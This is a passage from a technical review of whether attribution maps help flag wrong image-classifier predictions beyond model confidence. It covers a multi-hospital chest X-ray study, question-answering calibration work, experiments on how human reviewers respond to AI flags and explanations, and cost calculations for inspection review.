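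Map quality also varies widely between images. Over three training runs, the deletion score of ViT-Tiny's own maps on wafers averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Some of these maps were therefore poor, although on average they did better than the other networks' own maps. A reviewer of a flagged wafer can't tell from the average whether its map is one of the poor ones. An attacker can also alter a map without changing the prediction, and a good average on untampered images doesn't protect against this.

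A company that wants to flag predictions by their maps therefore has to test its own classifier on its own images, with a random order of removal for comparison. It should report the results for wrong predictions separately. These are usually a small share of all predictions in the test, so their maps could be much less faithful than the rest without changing the average much.

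## Whether the map adds anything to the model's confidence

An attribution map is useful for flagging only if it helps identify errors that confidence misses. The test of ΔIoU didn't settle whether it does, because the two rules flagged very different numbers of parts. X-MAP beat the classifier's own uncertainty in only one of six comparisons.

For many convolutional networks, the values in the map add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Their total therefore gives no information beyond the score, which is another reason to expect the map to add little to the model's confidence.

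### The map's total and the class score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived this for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A_k$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The network averages each feature map, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kc}$ for class $c$, and adds the results to a constant $b_c$:

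$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

A class activation map applies the same weights in every cell, without averaging:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up its cells gives the same sum in a different order:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero and summed the cells instead of averaging them, so the total equals the score. Averaging, as in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), only introduces the factor $HW$.

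The invented network from the first Grad-CAM example can illustrate this. Suppose it averages its two feature maps and gives them weights of 2 and −1.2 for "defective":

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Class activation map | Negative values cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3.6 | 0 |
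| Total | 5 | 6 | 2.8 | 8.8 |

The feature maps average 1.25 and 1.5, so the score minus its constant is 2 × 1.25 − 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. Multiplying this by 4, the number of cells, gives 2.8, which is the sum of the values in the class activation map.

Grad-CAM produces almost the same map for such a network. The score's gradient is $w_{kc}/HW$ at every cell of a feature map, so averaging the gradients makes no difference. Grad-CAM therefore generalises the class activation map, as Selvaraju and colleagues proved. In the example, its weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1.2/4 = −0.3, the same as before. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on eight chest X-rays, before cutting off negative values and after correcting for the factor $HW$. The largest difference was about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

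The cut-off breaks the map's exact link with the score because it removes the evidence against a class. If feature map 2 were zero everywhere except the bottom left, the score minus its constant would rise from 0.7 to 2.2, but the Grad-CAM map would not change. A doubtful prediction and a confident one can therefore have identical maps, so in this respect the displayed map contains less information than the score.

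The map contains positions, which the network discards when it averages the values. Swapping the values in the top and bottom rows would turn the map upside down but leave the score at exactly 0.7. Any new evidence about an error must therefore come from the map's layout. To judge whether a layout is suspicious, the software needs a reference from outside the map, such as the outline of the chest on an X-ray.

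The identity doesn't hold for every network. Standard VGG16 has further layers between the feature maps and the scores, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove such layers to compute their maps. The identity also fails for the many vision transformers that don't average their patches.

### When a second signal can help

The same problem affects other signals taken from inside a network. Before the last layer, the network represents an image as a long list of numbers, which that layer reduces to one score per class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that some differences in this list barely change the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class. Many proposed detectors instead measure how clearly the list separates one class from another. The confidence already reflects that separation, so these detectors add nothing when combined with it.

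Shin and Kim found one kind of signal that remained useful when combined with the model's confidence. To compute it, they remove the main directions in which the lists vary and measure how far the remainder lies from the nearest examples of the same class. This distance reflects something unusual about an image that the class scores mostly do not.

Recalculating the model's output in another form does not help. Gogulapati's test on photographs compared top-class probability with entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over all ten classes. The two ranked the images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Kalita and Singh also cite careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely outperformed simple ones.

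The layout of an attribution map avoids this kind of redundancy, at least in networks that average their feature maps. To help flag unreliable predictions, the layout must also differ between right and wrong ones.

### A test at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using two networks they trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The identity applies to DenseNet-121, because this convolutional network averages its last feature maps, but not to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

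They then evaluated both networks on 25,554 X-rays from three sites:

| Site | X-rays | Source of the labels | Decisions per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 21,834 | Text of radiology reports | 262,008 |
| Stanford Hospital | 720 | Consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists | 5,760 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 3,000 | Consensus of 5 radiologists | 36,000 |

A decision is one X-ray paired with one finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. There were 12 findings, 8 of which had labels at Stanford, so each network made 303,768 decisions.

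To score the layout of a map, they used anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total, enrichment $E$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame their X-rays. Multiplying every value in the map by ten would leave $E$ unchanged, so enrichment measures where the evidence is, not how much there is.

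Another network outlined the lungs and heart, and the software drew a slightly enlarged region around them. At each site, this region contained, on average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased.

Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses about positive calls, where the network reports that a finding is present:

1. At a new hospital, maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
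2. Maps for wrong calls are less concentrated on the chest than maps for correct ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves failure detection at new hospitals.

For the third hypothesis, the researchers built a detector from two measures of confidence. One was the margin between the score and the threshold, and the other was how little the output changed when the software mirrored the X-ray. They fitted this detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then compared the two versions on the other half and at the new hospitals.

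This imitates how a hospital would use such a check, since the developer would normally calibrate it before delivery. Errors were also common enough to study, with between 47% and 66% of positive predictions wrong, depending on the network and site.

### Where the maps pointed

The maps often highlighted the wrong place even when the disease was present. At Stanford, radiologists had outlined 520 findings, and other radiologists had marked the most representative point of each. Those points fell inside the outline for 88.8% of findings, compared with 57.5% for the peak of the Grad-CAM map with DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer.

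The rate also varied greatly by finding. At NIH, DenseNet's peak fell inside the marked area for 96% of enlarged hearts, which are large and always in roughly the same place. In Hanoi, the peak fell inside the marked area for only 5% of cases of thickening of the lining around the lungs.

The first hypothesis was partly right. DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The average over all findings hardly changed, because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. The transformer's maps were more concentrated in some cases and less in others. Engineers could use such shifts to detect that a network is working in new conditions, but not to tell whether its decisions have become less reliable.

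### Adding enrichment to confidence

The table gives the failure-detection AUROC for positive calls. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to the detector built from the two confidence measures.

| Network and site | Positive calls | Wrong | Margin | Enrichment | Confidence detector | Change with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 9,296 | 5,908 | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
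| DenseNet, Stanford | 480 | 226 | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 1,160 | 656 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 9,603 | 6,267 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 679 | 330 | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 1,502 | 946 | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance everywhere except with DenseNet in Hanoi. The margin did better in every row, although it was only a modest detector.

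Adding enrichment never helped noticeably. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. A gain of 0.011 would mean that the detector correctly orders about 11 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a right and a wrong call.

Enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin for positive calls, so redundancy does not explain the result. Chapagai and colleagues explain instead that a confident false alarm arises from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct call. DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites for both correct and wrong calls.

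Grad-CAM suits the transformer poorly, so the researchers also computed maps with LIME and SHAP for up to 500 X-rays per site. For the transformer, enrichment from these maps had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomization test described earlier, at least when it was applied to the last layers, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned.

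### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

At NIH, DenseNet's calls with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than other calls with the same confidence, so the detector fitted there gave enrichment a small negative weight, treating concentration on the chest as a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, calls with more concentrated maps were right more often. The weight therefore had the wrong sign, and the AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646.

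The AUROC of the enrichment score also rose from NIH to Hanoi with LIME (0.50 to 0.60) and SHAP (0.45 to 0.56), so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Much of it probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every map for infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, has 1.4. If 80 of 100 heart calls are right but only 20 of 100 infiltration calls are, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 calls. But it can't separate right calls from wrong ones within either finding. At a hospital where the two error rates were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.20.

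The Hanoi data fit this pattern. DenseNet made 195 positive calls for infiltration, but only 58 of the X-rays had it, so at least 70% of those calls were wrong. The median enrichment for infiltration calls was 1.33, compared with 1.94 for enlarged hearts. When Chapagai and colleagues examined each finding separately, DenseNet's enrichment was better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin was better than chance in 14. The transformer's enrichment was worse than chance in 6 of 23 combinations and better than chance in none.

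Other differences may have contributed. The NIH labels came from the text of reports, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings that the reports didn't mention, and their maps would have looked like those of other real findings. The Hanoi images were also all of adults X-rayed from back to front, while the other sites had many images taken from front to back.

Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction of enrichment's weight, which became clearly positive. But the AUROC rose by only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). So even where enrichment was informative by itself, it added no measurable benefit to confidence.

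Like enrichment, mirroring the X-ray transferred badly. It helped DenseNet's detector at Stanford, but in Hanoi the margin alone scored 0.685 and the detector with both confidence measures scored 0.669. Any extra signal can make a detector worse if its relation to errors changes between hospitals. This favours using the margin alone unless a hospital can check the combination on its own cases.

The difference is easier to see in terms of reviews. Suppose the Hanoi hospitals had reviewed half of DenseNet's 1,160 positive calls. The published error rates imply these results:

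| Calls sent to a doctor | Wrong calls among the 580 reviewed | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | about 412 | 71% |
| Lowest enrichment | about 364 | 63% |
| Random choice | about 328 | 57% |

Hanoi was the most favourable site for enrichment. At NIH, the half of calls with the highest enrichment had an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 63.6% for all calls. Reviewing the lower-enrichment half would have found slightly fewer errors than reviewing the same number of calls at random.

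### Missed findings

When the network predicts no disease, a concentrated map counts as a warning, for the reason given earlier. With this scoring, DenseNet's enrichment had an AUROC of 0.65 at NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi.

The margin scored 0.83, 0.70 and 0.84 on the same decisions, and it overlapped with enrichment as a signal. With the detector fitted at NIH, adding enrichment to the margin improved the AUROC by at most 0.002 for DenseNet and 0.008 for the transformer.

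Fitting the detector on local cases gave the only clear gains in the study. At Stanford, enrichment added 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it added 0.024 for DenseNet. All three confidence intervals exclude zero. In each case the refitted detector gave enrichment a strong negative weight, which the NIH data had not suggested, so a developer could not have set these weights before delivery.

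A hospital with enough labelled cases to do this could also use them to correct the network's thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. The potential benefit was much larger for some findings. At Stanford, 121 X-rays showed edema, or fluid in the lungs. With its NIH threshold, DenseNet detected edema in about one of them, and the transformer detected it in none. But DenseNet usually scored X-rays with edema higher than those without it (AUROC 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed cases while adding some false alarms.

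The bad thresholds may also explain part of the gain from enrichment. A threshold that is far too high makes a missed case look like a confident negative. Enrichment doesn't depend on the threshold, so it could partly make up for this. Measuring the gain again with corrected thresholds would test this, but Chapagai and colleagues don't report doing so.

### How far the result reaches

The study is large, compares enrichment directly with confidence, and fixed its main hypotheses in advance. The local refits and the results for individual findings came later and are exploratory. Some findings were rare, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford.

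The study's main limitation is that it tested only one way of scoring a map, which compared the map with a region as large as the chest. With DenseNet, fewer than 3% of positive calls had an enrichment below 1. Even if all of these calls had been wrong, flagging them at NIH would have caught fewer than 5% of the wrong calls. A check on the whole chest can detect a network that relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but DenseNet rarely seems to have done so.

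A narrower region might work better, although a plausible map there wouldn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited the maps of false alarms on the Hanoi data. Chapagai and colleagues report that Zain's team concluded that overlap with the radiologists' boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. The audit covered one dataset, so it could not have revealed a reversal between hospitals.

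The result doesn't cover comparisons between maps either. For DenseNet, enrichment from LIME correlated only weakly with enrichment from Grad-CAM or SHAP, and Chapagai and colleagues note that disagreement between methods might work differently as an error signal. They also didn't try attribution methods designed for transformers.

The null result comes from two architectures and one kind of image, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about factories or power lines. Its explanation should still apply wherever false alarms come from things that look like the target and appear in the same places, such as a stain on an insulator. The explanation is less relevant where errors come from the background, as when a network mistakes a reflection beside a part for a crack.

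### Other attempts to combine the two

Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when a chest X-ray system should hand a case to a person. Chapagai and colleagues call the gains marginal and note that the study used a single dataset. The gain in the malaria study described earlier was also small.

Stradiotti and colleagues did not test the combination, because they designed REX to detect poor explanations, not wrong predictions.

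The best evidence that attributions can add information beyond the model's confidence comes from work on text. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) studied a language model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on one collection of questions, applied it to three others, and trained a second model to predict whether each answer was correct.

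The second model received sums of attribution scores for different types of word. Suppose that, for the question "When did Curie move to Paris?", LIME gives "Curie" a score of 0.3 and "Paris" 0.2. The feature "proper nouns in the question" is then 0.5. If the names in a question have little effect on a model's answer, the answer may well be about someone else. The second model, a random forest, used 500 labelled examples from the new collection to learn which patterns were suspicious; Ye and Durrett didn't specify them.

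They also trained a version with the same word types but without the attributions, which isolates the contribution of the map. The table gives the average quality of the answers on a 100-point scale when the system answers only the questions it trusts most, averaged over different shares of questions answered:

| Detector | Misleading sentence added | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
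| Probabilities and text lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Adding attributions improved the results on all three datasets. The gains were 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA, and they were steady over 20 random splits of the data. SHAP did almost as well as LIME.

The gain was much larger in the first collection, at 6.4 points. Each passage there ended with an extra sentence that resembled the question but contained a false answer. When the system answered only the quarter of questions it trusted most, the quality of its answers was 92.3 with attributions, 82.9 without them and 72.4 with top-class probability alone. The extra sentence was designed to fool the model, so confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, much as it was for the attacked images in the study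 by Kalita and Singh.

Local labels can't fully explain why attributions helped here but not with positive calls on X-rays, since enrichment added nothing measurable in Hanoi even after a local refit. The difference more likely comes from how the map is summarised. Enrichment reduces each map to one number with a fixed meaning, while Ye and Durrett let the detector learn from many sums, each tied to a type of word. A comparable test on X-rays would give the detector the map's total in each part of the chest, separately for each finding, and compare that detector with one given only the finding and the confidence.

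Such a detector needs labelled cases from every new setting, and developers could use those cases to improve the classifier instead. For question answering, however, Ye and Durrett report some settings in which their detector outperformed a model retrained on data from the new dataset. A detector also works when a company can only send inputs to someone else's model and cannot retrain it.

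## What a reviewer can do with a flagged case, and what review costs

A flag leads to a correction only if the reviewer rightly disagrees with the classifier. The correction rate is the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. Floreale and colleagues assumed a rate of 100% when they calculated the gains from reviewing insulators, but experiments on how people respond to wrong AI outputs suggest it can be far lower.

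*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which language models rate videos of teaching. Experts checked its outputs, including some in which the researchers had planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught fewer errors when the system had missed something (40%) than when it had reported something that wasn't there (51%). The missed defects that ΔIoU is meant to flag are also errors of omission.

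A correction rate also depends on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled 50 medical images with help from a classifier. When borderline images counted as healthy, participants had accepted 354 of the classifier's mistakes, 247 of them false alarms. When the same images counted as diseased, they had accepted 533, all of them missed cases of disease.

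### Do people use the map to judge the model?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, one had learned to rely on the background, and one had trained on partly wrong labels. The table gives the median ratings for three mapping methods. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.)

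| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The maps marked the background, and most testers noticed that the highlighted area was not what they expected. Yet they rejected this model less firmly than the one trained on wrong labels, and some still recommended it. They judged the models mainly by the predicted breeds. That works if the tester can see that a label is wrong, but reviewers need a map for the cases where they can't.

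In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues describe a randomized study of hospital clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

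The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. For some patients, the researchers instead showed predictions from a deliberately biased model, which reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had the information that a map-based flag relies on, but it did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

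Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers less than inexperienced ones, but still often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

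In these experiments, nobody told the participants which predictions were doubtful. A flag does, so it might make reviewers more sceptical.

### Newer trials with clinicians and inspectors

The best result for heatmaps comes from two experiments with people doing their normal work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers made 9,600 assessments of electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Both groups did better with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone. The published version, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points.

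Most other trials have found smaller benefits or none. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found that the maps often had no effect on people's performance or even reduced it. Maps helped less often when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. An inspector reviewing a flagged part has a task about the image, because they must decide whether the part has a crack.

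Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But most of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, and the median number of clinicians was only 10. Two of the stronger studies found no benefit from maps:

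- 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a map as well. The last step was not statistically significant.
- 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. The two studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to provoke doubt, for example by presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses.

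Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same pattern with visual puzzles. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's prediction. Adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities made no significant difference. People agreed with correct predictions far more often than they reached the right answer after a wrong one.

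*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested adding attribution maps to another kind of explanation. The model first predicts features that a dermatologist would name, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then uses them to decide whether a skin lesion is malignant. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 images, and all could change the predicted features to see how the model's diagnosis changed. Half of them also saw the maps.

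With maps, 49 of 60 diagnoses were correct (81.7%), compared with 45 of 60 (75.0%) without them. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09, in a test that looked only for an improvement). The maps also had no measurable effect on how often participants agreed with the model, which was correct on 70% of the images.

A parallel test, in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, was inconclusive. Players who did not change the predicted features made the correct move more often with maps than without when the model was inaccurate (83.5% of moves compared with 75.7%), but slightly less often when it was accurate (83.4% compared with 86.6%).

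A study's design can produce larger gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they had always read the same scans without maps first, so the improvement may have come from seeing the scans a second time.

### What the reviewer should see

A review screen can show the classifier's answer, its map, both or neither. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a similar choice on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A confidence rule had flagged all 80 as doubtful, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right about half of them. For each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a message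 that the model had deferred to them, both or neither.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| Prediction | about 56.4% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

(The last two figures follow from the published averages.) Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Seeing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong.

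The photographs that the model misclassified also tended to be harder for the participants. Without seeing a prediction, they correctly classified only 50.5% of these, compared with 66.3% of the photographs the model got right. A reviewer will therefore probably correct a smaller share of the model's errors among flagged cases than their usual accuracy suggests.

Hiding the prediction can also have a drawback. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions for those six patients. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. It also hid some correct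 predictions to imitate an imperfect detector, and these made up about 11% of the hidden predictions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They also still saw predictions for the patient's other possible diseases, which may have distracted them. In an exploratory analysis, the problem mostly affected clinicians who had not used such tools before. This suggests that a hospital should hide all of the AI's predictions about a flagged patient, not just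 the doubtful one, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test that.

It may also be possible to show reviewers the evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI assistant had low confidence. Seeing the assistant's evidence without its judgement made them more accurate when the judgement was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing AI answers was less helpful in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which sent 122 low-confidence questions to people. The answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly, but had no significant effect on the other 76, where human help was most needed.

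For an image, the equivalent would be to outline the marked region without saying which class it supports. However, the outline may lead inspectors to neglect the rest of the part. An inspector who knows that ΔIoU flags only parts the network has passed can also infer the network's verdict from the flag. The factory could prevent this by mixing in parts that the network rejected.

Another option is to show the reviewer an argument against the prediction. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake. A model's predictions were wrong for 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw only the model's predictions, and a second also saw highlighted words that supported them. A third group saw those words along with a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. The fourth saw words for and against the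 first model's prediction, all taken from that model.

People who saw the second model's case accepted significantly fewer of the wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words. They also accepted fewer than the fourth group did, so the effect came from the second model's disagreement and not just from seeing words on both sides. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Rejecting one more of the 8 wrong predictions does not improve accuracy if the person also rejects one more of the 12 right ones. The method also applies only when the second model disagrees with the first, which happened on only 10% of the test reviews.

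A two-class classifier can partly substitute for a second model because it has a map for each class. An inspector could see what supports "defective" next to what supports "sound". But this display is more like the fourth group's than the third's, so it may reduce overreliance less than a second model would.

The simplest way to get an independent judgement is to ask the reviewer for it before showing them the classifier's output. The reviewer may still change it afterwards. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3%, while wrong advice lowered it by 7%. Because the first answer stays on record, software can send the case to a second person whenever the reviewer switches to the classifier's answer.

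These experiments favour telling reviewers that a case is doubtful, recording their decision, and only then showing the prediction and the maps. None of them tested people on cases flagged by a map-based rule, so the best display for those cases is still unknown.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that the flag precision is $p$, reviewers correct a share $q$ of the flagged errors, an uncorrected error costs $L$, and a review costs $c$. On average, a review prevents a loss of $pqL$, so it pays if

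$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Equivalently, an error must cost more than $1/(pq)$ times as much as a review, which is also the average number of reviews per corrected error. If reviewers wrongly overturn a share $u$ of the correct predictions they see, at a cost of $M$ each, the condition becomes

$$p\,q\,L > c + (1-p)\,u\,M$$

On KolektorSDD2, plain ΔIoU flagged 74 parts for the basic network, of which 10 were defective. An inspector who recognised every defect would therefore need 7.4 reviews per defect found. One who recognised 70% would find 7 defects and need 10.6 reviews for each. Review would then save money if a missed defect cost more than 10.6 times as much as a review, ignoring any sound parts that the inspector rejects by mistake.

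The decision to flag more parts depends on the additional reviews and the additional defects, not on the totals. The table applies this to the adversarial enhancement tested by Dong and colleagues, which flags many more parts:

| Network and step | Additional reviews | Additional defects flagged | Reviews per defect found, perfect inspector | Reviews per defect found, 70% correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
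| Basic, ΔIoU | 74 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Basic, adding enhancement | 411 | 7 | 59 | 84 |
| With attention, ΔIoU | 128 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| With attention, adding enhancement | 517 | 4 | 129 | 185 |

The enhanced version can prevent more losses than plain ΔIoU and still be a worse investment. Suppose a review costs €1 and a missed defect €50. On the network with attention, a perfect inspector using plain ΔIoU would prevent €500 of losses for €128, a net gain of €372. With the enhanced version, the inspector would review 645 flagged parts and prevent €700 of losses, a net gain of €55. The extra reviews would cost €517 and prevent only €200 of losses. With a correction rate of 70%, plain ΔIoU still gains €222, while the enhanced version loses €155.

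If a missed defect could cause an accident and cost €10,000, even 185 reviews per defect would be cheap. With a correction rate of 70%, the factory would catch about 96% of all defects with the enhancement and 94% without it.

Having a second inspector repeat the 128 reviews might be a better use of the inspectors' time. If each inspector independently recognised 70% of the defects, together they would recognise 91%. The second inspector would then find about 2 more defects, or one for every 61 reviews instead of one for every 185. This estimate is optimistic because both inspectors would probably miss the same faint cracks.

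In the earlier example of a factory where one part in a thousand is defective, using plain ΔIoU on the basic network would take about 800 reviews to catch each missed defect if the inspector corrected every error, and more than 1,100 if the inspector corrected 70% of them.

### When most flags are false alarms

The calculations so far treat the correction rate as fixed, but it may fall as false alarms become more common, because an inspector who has just cleared many sound parts may well look less carefully at the next one. On the network with attention, about one flagged part in 13 is defective with plain ΔIoU, compared with one in 46 with the enhancement.

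If the extra flags lowered the correction rate from 70% to 60%, the enhanced version would find 8.4 defects instead of the 7 found with plain ΔIoU, or one extra defect for every 369 extra reviews. At 50%, it would also find 7, so the 517 extra reviews would yield no extra defects.

Nobody has measured this effect on the Kolektor parts. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that too many false rejects slow production and reduce operators' confidence in the system. It describes automatic filters that remove false alarms before anyone sees them, but a filter that is too strict also removes real defects. In radiology, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites evidence that fatigue and mental load impair diagnosis. It therefore recommends keeping explanations short, although little of that evidence concerns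 explanations.

A factory can measure its own correction rate by slipping parts with known defects into the review queue. Estimating a rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 such parts. Their defects should resemble the ones the network misses, since obvious cracks would make the inspectors look better than they are. The planted parts should also be rare in the queue. In the *EduPanel* study, about a quarter of the ratings concerned outputs with planted errors, and people who expect that many errors probably look harder than inspectors who find one defect in a shift.
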